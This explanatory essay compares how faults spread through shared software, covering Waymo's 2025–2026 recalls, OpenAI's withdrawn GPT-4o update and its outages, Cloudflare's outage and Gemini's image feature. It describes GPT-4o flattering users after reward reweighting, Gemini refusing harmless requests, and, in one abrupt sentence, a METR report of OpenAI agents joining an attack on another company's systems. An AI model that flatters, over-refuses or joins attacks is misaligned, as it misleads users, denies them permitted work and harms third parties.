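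California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle road works and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall for all 4,488 of its cars. The company was still working on a repair at the time of the report (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). In the meantime, its robotaxis are to stay off freeways, although Waymo may test there outside California with human safety drivers (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

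### How quickly a fleet can be repaired

The second November recall, also of 4,488 cars, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The car seems not to have kept the officer's instruction in memory, although some commercial cars do this with traffic signs until they have driven past them.

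Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost exactly six months after the crash. The June update came six weeks after the Bay Area incidents and took two weeks to reach the fleet. Both were quick compared with replacing an airbag in every car, but slower than the overnight, fleet-wide fix people usually imagine.

A repair can also reach every car and still not work. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. All the affected cars already had new software when Waymo filed the report on 10 December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

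Floods led Waymo to recall 3,791 cars in May 2026, the third recall with an unfinished repair. According to NHTSA, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather by 20 April while it worked on a permanent remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

A company that runs a single fleet can contain a fault much faster than it can repair it. Waymo could take all its cars off the freeway with one decision, which nobody could do with several thousand human drivers who kept misreading the same traffic cones. But every passenger then loses freeway service at once, including those in cities where the cars had caused no trouble.

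### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI said it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the updated model in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if the two scores are added, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3.

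- If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66.
- If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

The training strengthens whichever kind of answer has the higher total score, so a moderate change in the weighting can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Its pre-release checks did not include a specific test for flattery.

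OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This repair was faster than any of Waymo's because OpenAI could return to an earlier model that it knew was better, while Waymo had no earlier version that handled closed lanes properly.

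The fault was in the weights, so it affected everyone who talked to that version of the model. The harm probably grew only in proportion to the number of users, unlike in San Francisco, where each stalled car made it harder to move the others.

The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company's systems in July.

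### Outages that stopped text and video together

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models all failed for up to about four hours. According to OpenAI, its engineers had installed new monitoring software that caused every server to send resource-intensive requests to the system that coordinates them. In the largest groups of servers, the requests overwhelmed that system.

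OpenAI had tried the software on a smaller group of servers, where it caused no trouble. Stored network addresses then kept the services running for a while, which hid the problem while the installation continued. The engineers soon identified the cause, but they needed the overloaded system to remove the new software, so they first had to reduce its load and add capacity.

The failure spread from one application to another, and to other companies' products that depended on OpenAI's service, because they used the same infrastructure. It had nothing to do with how the models generate text or video.

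On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and sites that had nothing to do with AI. Cloudflare traced it to a database change that doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the traffic software. The bot detector uses machine learning, but the fault was in ordinary code and would have occurred with any file that was too large.

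### Image generators

There doesn't seem to be a recorded case of image generators from several companies failing at the same time because of a fault in their models. The closest event involved only Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after users found that it showed historical groups, such as German soldiers in 1943, with an implausible mix of ethnicities.

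Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored pictures of people for some paying users in August, using a newer image model. As with GPT-4o, the fault reached everyone through one product, and removing the feature was quicker than correcting it.

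If several image generators failed at once, the problem could go unnoticed for longer because a picture rarely has immediate physical consequences. If three companies' generators all began drawing a certain machine wrongly, users might think the mistakes were unrelated.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Shared software spreads improvements as well as faults. A successful update can improve thousands of cars, while a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Waymo's latest claim, which Rivers repeats, is that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but this is based on Waymo's own analysis.

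An earlier comparison, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, used a method that is easier to judge. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took human crash rates from police records for the same areas, adjusted them for the streets where Waymo drives most, and allowed for minor injury crashes that people don't report. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the uncertainty range was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer.

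Outside evidence supports this. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, although Waymo employees took part in that study too. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because many more of them were on the road.

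These results are good evidence that the average Waymo trip is safer than a trip with a human driver on the same city streets. Kusano and colleagues left out freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened. Those failures caused no collisions, so they wouldn't have counted as crashes anyway. A stalled car that delayed an ambulance wouldn't have counted as a crash either.

### Which failures spread

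The table gives the most likely source of each failure and how far it spread.

| Incident | Source of the failure | What the systems shared | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | Too many requests for confirmation | Infrastructure and driving software | Waymo's cars in one city |
| Wuhan stoppage | Unclear | Unclear, but probably infrastructure | Baidu's cars in one city |
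| Closed freeway lanes | Perception and priorities, probably learned | Probably weights | Waymo's cars in several cities |
| Police hand signals | Response to an officer out of sight, possibly learned | Driving software, possibly weights | One known crash, though all the cars needed the update |
| GPT-4o | Training on users' ratings | Weights | Users of one model |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Tuning for variety | One product, probably including weights | Users of one product |
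| OpenAI outage | Monitoring software on servers | Infrastructure | Text, video and other companies' products |
| Cloudflare outage | An oversized file | Infrastructure | Many companies |

Only the last two failures stopped services at more than one company, and both were infrastructure failures. This fits the view that shared suppliers are the main danger. None of the learned faults is known to have appeared in another company's model at the same time, and none spread between chatbots, image generators and cars.

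The record is weaker evidence about driving than about chatbots, because few companies run large driverless fleets and Waymo's is by far the biggest in the United States. A competitor's cars might also have driven between the cones on 18 May, but there may have been none on that road. Outages are much easier to notice than similar mistakes by different systems, so they are probably overrepresented among the known cases.
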